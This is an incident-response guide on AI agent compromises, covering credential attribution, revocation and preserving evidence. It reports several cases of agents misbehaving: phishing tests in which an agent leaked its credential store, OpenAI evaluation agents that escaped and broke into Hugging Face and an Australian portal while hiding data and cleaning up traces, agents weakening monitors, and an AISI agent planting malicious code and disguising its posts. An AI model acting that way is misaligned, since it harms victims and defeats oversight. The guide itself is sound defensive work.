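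### What a log cannot settle

Records of an action don't always identify the task behind it. Surapani and colleagues point out that in a workflow with several agents, every step can carry a valid identity while nothing preserves the chain from the last action back to the person's request. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that this chain cannot in general be recovered from ordinary logs.

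A delegation is a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. The responder wants to match each logged event to the delegation, among those in force, under which it ran. A normal log records the actor, action, resource and outcome of each event, and a tracing tool may add which event led to which. If none of these fields encodes the delegation, the log would look the same if the events had run under different delegations, so the responder can't determine the correct match from the log alone.

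An agent might work for two colleagues, Alice and Bob, under one account. If it reads a contract, reads a chat channel and posts a file to an outside address within the same ten minutes, the log is identical whether Alice's task or Bob's led to the posting. If each event belongs to exactly one delegation, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign *n* events to two delegations, so six events allow 64. Mishra and Sharad's illustration is flawed because its two supposedly different assignments pick out the same three events, but their proof doesn't depend on it. Permissions can rule out some assignments, though they help least when the delegations are broad. For example, if Bob never had access to the contracts folder, the agent read the contract for Alice.

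Many teams instead attach a session or task identifier to each event. Mishra and Sharad argue that this falls short because agents on different hosts produce separate sessions for one task, retries open new sessions under the same delegation, and a flat identifier can't show that one delegation gave rise to another. They recommend a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to every tool call as it happens and records which delegations came from which. The gateway has to be in place before the incident. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis, but their proof is sound.

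Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are even harder to trace. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, the common authorisation protocol OAuth 2.0 handles one delegation well, from a user to a client program, but no production system can prove who authorised an action three or four delegations along. No standard makes the logs of three companies consistent enough to cross-reference either. An organisation that logs its own handovers can still pass SC Media's test for agents that it runs itself, but once the chain enters a supplier's systems, the organisation has to contact the supplier.

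### Borrowed logins and common accounts

The lookup fails at its first step if the identifier in the log belongs to several users. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 43% of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts, 31% let them operate under human identities, and 68% could not clearly distinguish the activity of agents from that of people. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% gave agents dedicated identities and that many organisations mixed several arrangements. The survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but shared accounts are clearly common.

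When an agent impersonates its user, in South's sense, either of them could have produced any given log entry. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, rules out impersonation for that reason and because the agent inherits all of the person's access. If the agent holds a delegated token, responders can withdraw its grant without affecting the person's account, but if it has the person's password or browser session, stopping it means locking the person out too.

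A common service account has the opposite problem, since no individual appears in the log. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives the example of an agent that processes expense reports with a static key. The log shows that the agent's service account called the expenses system, but not whose expense claim led to the call. Putting a proxy in front of the agents to keep the key from them can make this worse, because, as Thakker warns, one shared credential behind a proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs. A proxy that authenticates each agent separately may still have its own record that tells them apart, so responders should ask for it.

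When the identifier is no help, the team has to rely on indirect clues.

| Clue | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Whether a call came from the agent's host | Several agents may share an address, and a hijacked agent calls from its usual one |
| Session identifier | Which entries belong to one login | One task may run across several sessions |
| Timing | Bursts too fast for a person, or activity while the person was away | Agents working in the same minute look alike |
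| The host's tool-call history | Which agent sent a call, and after which request | It may omit the arguments, or the agent may have been able to edit it |

The host's history is the strongest clue because it is the only one that connects a call to a request. Its value depends on how much it records about each call. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can see that the action happened but cannot reconstruct it. Two agents that query the same table every few minutes would look the same in such a log. If the history includes the arguments, the team can match them against the service's log call by call.

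The person whose login the agent borrowed can also help establish who acted. Someone who was in a meeting at 14:20, for example, knows they didn't download four hundred files then. Asking them takes one phone call, and responders to conventional incidents routinely do this.

Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell whether someone has stolen it. The usual sign is a call that is missing from the agent's own history, but if five programs use the account, the call may have come from any of the other four. The team has to check those programs' records before it can conclude that an outsider is responsible. If it can't finish within the time limit, the safer assumption is that someone has stolen the credential.

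### Finding what depends on the credential

A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) said that an agent at their company had been using an expired credential, and nobody noticed until there was a major outage. Tracing the cause took a long time because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. Revoking a credential without knowing who uses it could cause a similar outage, since revoked and expired credentials fail in much the same way. This is one anecdote from a survey by the password-manager company 1Password, but the kind of failure is ordinary.

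The issuing service's log is the best place to start listing what depends on the credential. The team groups the credential's log entries by source address and client name, and each group is probably one dependent. The logs have to cover enough time to include the least frequent regular job. A payroll export that runs on the last working day of the month may not appear in a week of logs.

The team can then search code repositories, configuration files and the secrets manager for the credential's identifier, and ask its registered owner what else uses it. Neither step is sure to find every use. About a quarter of the respondents in 1Password's survey hardcode credentials into scripts or configuration files, and some of those files will be on laptops that no search covers.

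A quicker way to find what else depends on the credential is to suspend the identity for a few minutes and see what breaks. This finds only programs that run during those minutes, and it may miss any that still hold a valid token. It is also a poor choice during a payment run.

Organisations that rotate credentials regularly will find it easier to identify what depends on them, because each rotation breaks whatever somebody forgot to update. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, a third of organisations did not know how often they rotated their agents' credentials. Those organisations probably can't list the dependents either.

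### Finding what else the agent could read

The agent may also have been able to read other credentials, which the team might have to revoke too. An inventory of the credentials that someone deliberately assigned to the agent will miss many of them.

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests by the identity company Okta on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that can read files, search the web and, if the user allows it, run commands. For one test, the testers built a website for a fictitious pie business, with an enquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details, and told the agent to fill in the form. The agent put its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens. Its instructions mentioned that it had access to a credential management tool, but nobody had asked it to reveal any credentials.

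That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result doesn't show how often a mainstream agent would do this. Kirk and Daly also tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. These often spotted suspicious requests, and in one exchange an agent refused to supply code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. But an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's built-in password store, because the user had once chosen "always allow" for that item. In another test, an agent supplied the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then warned that the token was exposed and that the user should revoke it. The report describes individual tests and gives no failure rates.

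For a responder, it matters less how likely the agent was to leak a secret than whether it could. The list should therefore cover secrets that were merely within reach:

- keys in environment variables and configuration files on the agent's host, including the agent's own settings
- entries in password managers and keychains that the agent could open without asking again
- passwords that users typed into the chat, which may survive in the conversation or the agent's memory
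- refresh tokens stored beside short-lived access tokens
- keys inside the tickets, documents and code that the agent could search

The team should work from the permissions the agent actually had, because approval records are a poor guide to what it could reach. In 1Password's survey, agents at about four in ten organisations reached data outside their approval.

Revoking every credential on the list could cause forty small outages. How many to revoke depends on the type of incident. If an attacker controlled the agent and it could send text outside the organisation, the team should treat every secret the agent could read as stolen unless a reliable record shows that the agent never opened it. If no attacker was involved, the team can start with the secrets that the agent's history shows it read. In both cases, the team should first revoke the credentials that open other stores of credentials.

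A proxy that attaches credentials at the moment of the call shortens the list of keys the agent could have leaked, because the agent never sees the ones the proxy attaches. A hijacked agent can still misuse the services behind the proxy. Thakker adds that a vault on the same machine as the agent moves the secret without protecting it.

### When one credential stands behind many agents

In Microsoft Entra, an administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for a kind of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a post by the research group of a monitoring company, explains that these agents have no credentials of their own. The blueprint has the only credential, which authenticates every identity made from that blueprint.

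Whoever controls the blueprint can act as any of its agents, with all of that agent's permissions, even if the agent is in another organisation's tenant (Entra's term for an organisation's separate directory). Datadog puts the limit at 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Microsoft says this limit doesn't apply to its own platforms, such as Copilot Studio, so blueprints there may have more.

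According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, and an agent identity's actions appear under the same type as an ordinary application's. Another page of Microsoft's documentation describes two fields that help, one for the type of agent and one for the blueprint's ID. A responder can use that ID to find the parent blueprint and then list its other agents in the admin centre. Agents can also inherit permissions from the blueprint, and Datadog notes that these don't show on the agent's own page, so checking only that page can miss them.

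Microsoft lets administrators disable agents at three levels. The effects below come from its own documentation, including Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*.

| What the administrator disables | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One agent identity | That agent gets no new tokens | The blueprint's other agents, and anyone who has the blueprint's credential and can act as them |
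| The blueprint | All its agents, and the creation of new ones | Agents made from other blueprints |
| All agent identities, by a tenant-wide policy | Sign-in by every agent identity | Older agents that the tenant registered as ordinary applications; agents acting on behalf of a signed-in user, unless another policy covers them |

If an attacker has planted instructions in one agent's inbox, or an agent has gone outside its task, disabling that one identity is enough and the others keep working. If the blueprint's credential has leaked, disabling one agent barely helps, because the thief can switch to another. The team has to disable the blueprint and replace its credential, which halts every agent made from it, including any in other companies. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that the command for disabling a blueprint now reads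 "Disable in all tenants" and that the instructions warn of failures elsewhere.

Microsoft's incident guidance tells administrators to rotate credentials before re-enabling a compromised agent. It doesn't specify which credentials, but the agent has none of its own, so this must mean the blueprint's credential. Every other agent from that blueprint relies on the same credential, so someone has to coordinate the change with their owners. Deleting the blueprint is more drastic because it also removes its agents. Microsoft allows 30 days to undo a deletion, but disabling is the better choice while the team is still investigating.

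A customer that uses agents built on another company's blueprint can neither see nor change the blueprint's credentials, according to a later post in the same Datadog Security Labs series. The customer can learn from sign-in logs what type of credential the blueprint used, but can't detect one that an intruder has added and not yet used. It can disable the agents in its own tenant and reduce their permissions, but has to rely on the publisher for the rest of the response.

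### When a vendor holds the credential

In August 2025 this dependence on a supplier became a problem for hundreds of companies at once. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors to its customers' websites. Customers had given Drift OAuth tokens to read and write records in their accounts at Salesforce, a customer database service. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

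*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for further credentials, including Amazon Web Services keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. So many were exposed because the chat agent's maker kept all those customers' credentials in one place, not because the agent itself did anything wrong.

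Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, notes that every organisation validated the stolen tokens in isolation and had no shared way to learn that another had found a problem. In each customer's log, the calls came from an integration the customer had approved. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells products that address this problem, but the description is accurate.

The response also shows that a dependency list can stay incomplete for days after revocation. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. According to Kolhe, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, did not hear about it until 23 August. The stolen data included 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens, which were unprotected in the meantime. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that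 on 9 August the intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

A customer that replaced only its Salesforce token on 20 August therefore left its other Drift connections exposed for another eight days. It should have listed everything it had ever connected to Drift and replaced the credentials for all of it. A customer can compile that list from Drift's settings page and each service's record of connected applications, without relying on the vendor's investigation.

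Larsen and colleagues suggest attributing activity using the same kinds of clues a team would use for a shared account. Customers could search their logs for the published network addresses and user-agent strings, review the activity of the account that Drift used, and ask Salesforce for the queries the intruders ran. One of the published user-agent strings belongs to a widely used Python library, so a match on it alone would flag many harmless scripts. The intruders deleted their query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs.

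### What separate identities make possible

If every agent had its own identity, a responder could skip most of the searching described above and cut off one agent without affecting the rest. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this on a small scale. He built a mock records service and planted a canary credential in it, a fake key that no legitimate user should need. If a client used the key, a gateway in front of the service blocked that client for 15 minutes. The block applied to the client's identity, so it held even if the client also had a valid key.

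In his fourth study, on 14 November 2026, groups of AI agents attacked the service while one legitimate agent tried to do its work. Each agent had its own signed identity. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the fake key, and the gateway cut them off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after giving them the key. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

The 39 to 59 seconds are mostly the time the agents took to use the key, not the gateway's response time, since the gateway blocked each agent as soon as it used the key. The others kept their access because Ghifiardi had designed the identities so that blocking one could not affect another. An earlier study in the same paper is better evidence that blocking can be this selective. In a single test on Google Cloud, an attacker was blocked within about 0.3 seconds of a suspicious login, while a legitimate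 client completed all 100 of its requests.

In a different run of the fourth study, the gateway also cut off the legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it read a page containing the fake one and chose to use that instead. Canary credentials rest on the assumption that honest users have no reason to touch them, which fails when an agent tries whatever looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating such an alert as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible action.

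The study is very small, with one run of each setup. These two runs each had six agents and used one mock service and small models on a single computer. Some attackers failed only because they kept requesting an address that didn't exist. The study shows that selective blocking works when the identities are in place and that this kind of false alarm can happen, but it doesn't show how often either would happen in a company. A team can rarely issue such narrow identities during an incident, so how to do it is a question for when the team replaces the agent.

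### From the answers to the next step

The table below combines the two questions. It separates incidents in which only the agent is at fault, because it was hijacked or went outside its task, from those in which an outsider may have a copy of the credential. A team that reaches its time limit without finding out whose credential it is should use the row for a shared account with unknown dependents.

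If revoking a shared credential could put someone's safety at risk, for instance because a hospital system depends on it, an administrator may be able to reduce the credential's permissions to what that system needs instead. This leaves a thief with some access, so it is only a stopgap until the system has a new credential.

| Credential | Dependents | If only the agent is at fault | If an outsider may have a copy |
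|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | None, or they can wait | Revoke | Revoke |
| The agent's own | Known and urgent | Keep the agent on hold, give the dependents a new credential, then revoke | Revoke now and alert the dependents' owners |
| The agent's own | Unknown | Suspend the identity for a few minutes, note what fails, then revoke | Revoke now and watch for failures |
| Shared account | Known | Pause the agent, move the other users to separate credentials, then revoke | Revoke now and restore the most urgent users first |
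| Shared account | Unknown | Pause every agent that can use it, list dependents from the logs until the time limit, then revoke | Revoke now and use the failures to complete the list |
| A person's login | That person's work | Withdraw the agent's grant, or reset the login if the agent had the password | Reset the password, end all sessions and call the person |
| A parent credential, such as a blueprint's | Every agent under it | Disable the one agent | Disable the parent and replace its credential |
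| Held by a vendor | Your own processes that use the vendor's agent | Withdraw the vendor's access at your service | Withdraw it, and replace every other credential the vendor held |

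## What left the organisation and which evidence to save first

Several rows of that table depend on whether an outsider may have a copy of the credential, and the best evidence of that is a record of what left the organisation. The team has to revoke any key the agent sent out, whoever it belonged to, and if the agent sent out a customer list, somebody will have to tell the customers. The records that could show what left are in several systems, some of them outside the organisation, and the steps that stop an agent can delete a few of these records.

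### Where the records are

Many organisations send outgoing web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs the time, destination and amount of data. Their DNS server can log each domain name a machine looks up. Encryption usually hides the contents from both, so these logs show where data may have gone but not what it was. Cloud services and SaaS products (software that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet) keep audit logs of what each account did.

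The remaining records are specific to agents. A tool gateway, if the organisation has one, logs the calls between the agent's host and its tools. The agent's trace is the host's history of the task, including the prompts, tool calls and results. The model vendor, the company that runs the model, may also keep the text the host sent and the text the model returned. Because the host passes each tool result back to the model, the vendor's copy can include the results as well as the calls.

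| Record | Who holds it | How long it typically lasts | Could the agent have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and DNS logs | The organisation's network team or its cloud provider | Days to months, depending on volume and settings | Only if it gained control of the proxy or DNS server |
| Cloud and SaaS audit logs | The service, though customers can usually export them | Often 90 days | Rarely the entries, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to turn logging off |
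| Tool gateway log | Whoever runs the gateway, which may be a supplier | Whatever the operator has set | Not if the gateway runs on a separate machine with its own credentials |
| Agent's trace | The agent's host, or the vendor if the vendor hosts the agent | Sometimes only until the session ends | Yes, if the agent could write to the place that stores it |
| Model vendor's records | The vendor | Whatever the contract sets; some customers choose no retention | No |

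A TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical retention period for audit logs. The other lifetimes are general ranges that a team should replace with its own settings. The article also reports that agents have weakened their own monitors, and it advises companies to store logs from the systems an agent acts on somewhere the agent cannot reach.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face show why the last column needs checking case by case. One of the few ways out of their test environment was Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had gained administrator rights on that server by late June 2026. From then on, a log stored only there was no more trustworthy than the agents' own account of what they had done.

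### Why a clean firewall log proves little

A firewall log lists the connections that an organisation's rules allowed or blocked. If it shows nothing unusual, the agent probably didn't try a forbidden route, but data may still have left through a permitted service, as it did at the internet provider. Email is only one such route. A coding agent can commit a file to a repository that outsiders can read. Fetching a web page also sends data out, because the site's owner receives the full web address, which can have text added to it. In each case the log shows an approved program connecting to an approved service.

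In the Hugging Face intrusion, much of the data travelled through the company's own platform. The agents received the output of their commands through its public interface and through datasets they controlled there, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI adds that agents also used public paste sites and notification services. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Searching the outgoing traffic for the archive's name or contents would not have found it.

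Starting from the agent's side is usually more productive. The team lists everything the agent read, with times, and then every later call that could have carried data out. Suppose the invoice agent read 400 customer records at 14:05. It had sent one email at 14:02, it sent another at 14:09, and it fetched three web pages at 14:11. The first email cannot contain the records because the agent sent it before reading them. The second could, so someone reads the mail service's copy, which the agent can't have changed. At about 200 bytes each, the records total 80 kilobytes. Three web addresses of ordinary length hold a few kilobytes, so the page fetches could have carried some of the records but not all 400.

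However, those three addresses could easily have carried a 40-character API key. Comparing sizes can rule out the theft of a database but not of a credential, so the earlier advice about secrets the agent could reach still applies.

The list also has to include calls that sent nothing themselves. SC Media points out that a change to one database record can trigger automated workflows that spread it to other systems before anyone notices the incident. If the invoice agent marks a customer's debt as overdue, the accounting system may email that customer's file to an outside collection agency, while the agent's trace shows only the edit.

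### What containment can destroy

Revoking a credential can also lock responders out of the agent's traces. Some hosts write traces to a storage service using the agent's own credential, so a team that revokes it may need another way to read them.

Killing the process loses whatever existed only in the machine's memory, including the text the model was working from, open network connections and the list of sub-agents still waiting for instructions. It can also leave half-finished work, which Saul (2026) describes as corrupted downstream state in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, and this makes the evidence harder to interpret. If an order has no matching invoice, investigators need a record of the exact time of the kill to tell whether an attacker deleted the invoice or the agent was stopped before writing it.

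Deleting the agent can remove its settings, stored memory and identity together, leaving logs that refer to an identifier no longer in the directory. Disabling the agent stops everything that deletion would, so there is no reason to delete it during an incident. Pausing the host with its memory and disk intact avoids most of these losses.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, federal guidance from October 2026 also asks AI developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the environments the agents ran in, to the extent an investigation needs them. A company that rents its model has no weights to save, but it can record the exact model version and ask the vendor to keep that version available.

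### The checklist and the order of collection

SC Media's guide names six kinds of evidence that a response to an agent incident needs. Each is vulnerable to a different event.

| Kind of evidence | What to save | What most often destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The agent's instructions, the user's request, the documents and messages it read, and its memory | The end of the session |
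| Tool and capability inventory | The tools the agent could call and what each could do | An update to the agent or to a connected server |
| Action log with decision trace | Every tool call with its arguments and result | Automatic deletion of old logs |
| Authority and delegation record | The agent's permissions, the credential's issuing record and whoever started the task | Revocation, or someone tidying up permissions |
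| Output and downstream propagation log | What the agent sent or changed, and the workflows this triggered | Later edits in the systems that received it |
| Configuration snapshot | The agent's settings at the time, which matter again before a restart | A hurried fix |

Infosecurity Magazine would add to the authority record why a policy allowed each important action, including the policy version and any human approval. Many organisations won't have that information. Saul says that AI-specific evidence exists only if the organisation collected it before the incident, and that customers lack prompt logs and agents' decision traces, among other records. There is also no settled standard to follow, because NIST is still examining how its log-management guidance should cover such records, according to MeriTalk.

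The checklist gives no order of collection. Investigators of ordinary intrusions collect the most perishable items first, and for an agent that suggests the following sequence:

1. **The live session.** Copy the paused agent's context, working memory, running processes and open connections.
2. **The sandbox's disk.** Include temporary files, because many hosts wipe the disk when the session ends.
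3. **Waiting tasks and messages to or from sub-agents.** Other agents may pick these up within minutes.
4. **Permissions and grants.** Export them along with the credential's identifier.
5. **Anything the agent posted outside the organisation.** The agent, its operator or the platform may edit or remove public comments, files and repositories at any time.
6. **The agent's trace and the gateway's log.**
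7. **Proxy and DNS logs.**
8. **Cloud and SaaS audit logs.** Start with the service that deletes its logs soonest.

Only the first four have to be copied before revocation, and a practised team can do that within the 15 minutes Nakash allows for his whole procedure. If harm is still under way and no hold will stop it, the team should revoke anyway and accept the loss of evidence. The vendor's records fall outside this sequence because the team can't copy them itself. Someone should ask the vendor to preserve them at the very beginning, since this takes one message and only the vendor can stop the deletion.

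Prompts, traces and memory dumps often contain working credentials, so the team should store the copies as carefully as it would a password file and avoid pasting them into an outside service.

### Recording decisions instead of reasons

SC Media recommends building the investigation on a decision trace, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. It advises against relying on the agent's explanation of its own actions. Most AI systems in production don't expose the model's internal reasoning, and where a platform does provide a summary of it, nobody has verified that the summary matches what the model computed.

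In the hijacked-inbox example from the first section, one step of the trace might show that the assistant had just read an email containing the words "forward last month's contracts", chose the forwarding tool, and received a success response from the mail service. The assistant's own summary might give the reason for sharing the contracts as the user's auditor needing them, even though the trace shows that no user mentioned an auditor.

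Investigators work backwards from the harmful action to the step where the agent departed from its task. According to SC Media, the cause at that step may be a misread parameter, a poor choice of tool or a safety instruction lost when the context window filled up. The guide later calls for logs of why the agent made each decision, which conflicts with its warning about reasoning unless "why" means the inputs the agent had when it chose.

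An article in Business News This Week, which promotes a security product from Check Point, lists six questions to ask about each input: where it came from, how far the organisation trusts it, why it was in the task, how current it is, how sensitive it is, and which decision it influenced. A good trace contains the answers to the first five. The sixth is harder to answer, because two inputs may have arrived together. A team that saved the context and configuration can test an input's influence by rerunning the step in simulation, for example ten times with the suspicious email and ten times without it, because the model's output varies from run to run. If the agent forwards the contracts in eight of the ten runs with the email and in none without it, the email is very probably the cause.

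The agent's stated reasoning is still worth saving as a source of leads. OpenAI used its agents' reasoning to explain why they targeted Hugging Face, and it plans to monitor such reasoning more closely. OpenAI can read its own models' raw reasoning, but most companies that buy an agent get a summary at best.

### What it took to reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had better records than most victims will have, but it still took two weeks to publish a full account. The main dates come from the two companies' own reports.

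| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents gain access to the public internet |
| 11 | An agent first runs a command on Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Last recorded action by the agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having revoked and replaced the affected credentials |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
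| 19 | A monitoring alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity by its agents |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Any team that expects to use AI for this work should choose and test such a model before an incident.

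The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which the company grouped into some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over those 108 or so hours, the agents averaged roughly 160 actions an hour. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July and fall to 1,130 on the last day, when the agents were also cleaning up after themselves.

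Most of that detail came from a code sandbox hosted outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators deciphered most of the encrypted commands and matched them against its platform logs. If the sandbox's operator had wiped the machine first, Hugging Face would have had only its own logs. This is why the list above puts material outside the organisation ahead of its own audit logs.

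Some of the evidence was misleading. Rob Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident. He writes that the log was full of the agents' monologues and that they had scattered test code that looked like rootkits (malware that hides deep inside an operating system). Hugging Face could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee concludes that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an AI agent may have partly made up. That is sensible for restoring machines, but a clean server has no record of what data the old one sent.

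The agents were traced to OpenAI a week after their last recorded action and four days after the disclosure. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring at OpenAI.

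The match worked because Hugging Face could still identify credentials it had cancelled. Before revoking a credential, a team should therefore record its identifier and, if it can, a hash of the secret, which is a fingerprint that matches only that secret and doesn't reveal it.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents. On 5 July it took the compromised Artifactory server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The stored files included messages that agents had left for one another, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how much those messages mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents escaped again through a different vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine cites an independent investigation that counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files during the evaluation. OpenAI now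 accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Someone should read at least a sample of the evidence before the agent restarts.

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the agents had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on, and some operational records of search queries. It had revoked the affected credentials without waiting for these findings, since that decision required knowing only that an intruder had reached the credentials.

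### How long the records last

Hugging Face noticed its own intrusion. An organisation that learns of one from somebody else may find that its logs have already expired.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A log that keeps entries for 90 days would have deleted its first entries about the intrusion six days after that email.

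That count starts on an American date and ends on an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Just under 83 days had therefore passed, and a 90-day log would have begun deleting the relevant entries early on 17 September. Measured against that deadline, the agency's response looks like this:

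- On 11 September, at 2.12 p.m., staff found the email in an inbox that they checked once a day. Less than six days remained.
- On 15 September, after a weekend and two days of validation, they confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. About a day and a half remained.
- On 18 September they were still reviewing logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. A 90-day log would already have lost the first entries.

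The agency evidently still had something to review, so its retention window may have been longer. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days and moved at the same pace would have lost the evidence while deciding whether the warning was genuine. Whoever receives such a notice should export the logs, or suspend their deletion, before checking whether it is genuine. This takes minutes and does no harm if the notice is a hoax.

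OpenAI used up more of the log-retention window than the agency did. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after the access, when a 90-day log would have kept the records for another 36 days. The company told the press that it spent the time until September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

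The same calculation applies to other incidents. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so a 90-day log would have kept the record for only 18 more days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and a 90-day log would have lost the records of those breaches about a month before that confirmation. Saul advises organisations to check that they keep logs for at least their mean time to detect an incident. That minimum is too short, because it loses the evidence whenever detection takes longer than average, which is when nobody remembers what happened. Six months would have covered all three incidents, and keeping audit logs for longer usually costs little compared with keeping full prompts and traces.

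Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. It then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

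The hour is measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days by then. In that time one agent had created fake identities, messaged real people and edited its earlier public posts to look harmless when somebody challenged them. AISI had allowed internet access, so none of this broke a network rule, and only the use of Tor stood out in general monitoring. If the agent had used ordinary web connections, the alert might have come much later.

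The comparison with Services Australia is also uneven, because AISI ran the agents itself, held their complete transcripts and could switch them off. Services Australia had only its own server logs and an email. Most companies will be in AISI's position with agents they host and in Services Australia's position with agents run by others, for which they need to keep logs longer.

### How the answer changes the decision

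If the records confirm that data left, the team immediately revokes any credentials it contained. The team also revokes the agent's own credential if anything can still get out. But if a hijacked assistant forwarded one contract by email, the assistant is now on hold, and its token never appeared in text the model could read, discovering the email doesn't make revoking the token more urgent. The team's time is better spent telling the people whose data was in the contract.

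If complete logs show that nothing left the organisation, revocation can usually wait until a replacement is ready, provided that the hold stays in place. Logs are complete only if they cover every route the agent's permissions allowed, for the whole period since its task began, and were written by systems beyond the agent's control. The team can test this by checking that a known action, such as a routine email the agent sent that morning, appears in every log that should contain it.

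SANS asks security leaders whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their software or only say that they had found no evidence of it. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "verified" its published packages as clean, but had "found no evidence" of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Only verification is strong enough to justify leaving a credential in use.

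When logs are incomplete, the team should assume the worst that the gap allows and revoke only the credentials that could have leaked. If forty minutes of the proxy log are missing, and other records show that the agent opened two documents before or during that time, the team should treat both documents as disclosed and revoke any credentials in them. If nobody can tell what the agent opened, the team should assume that every secret within its reach was disclosed. If the agent or an intruder caused the gap, for instance by switching off logging, that is itself a sign of compromise and justifies revoking immediately.

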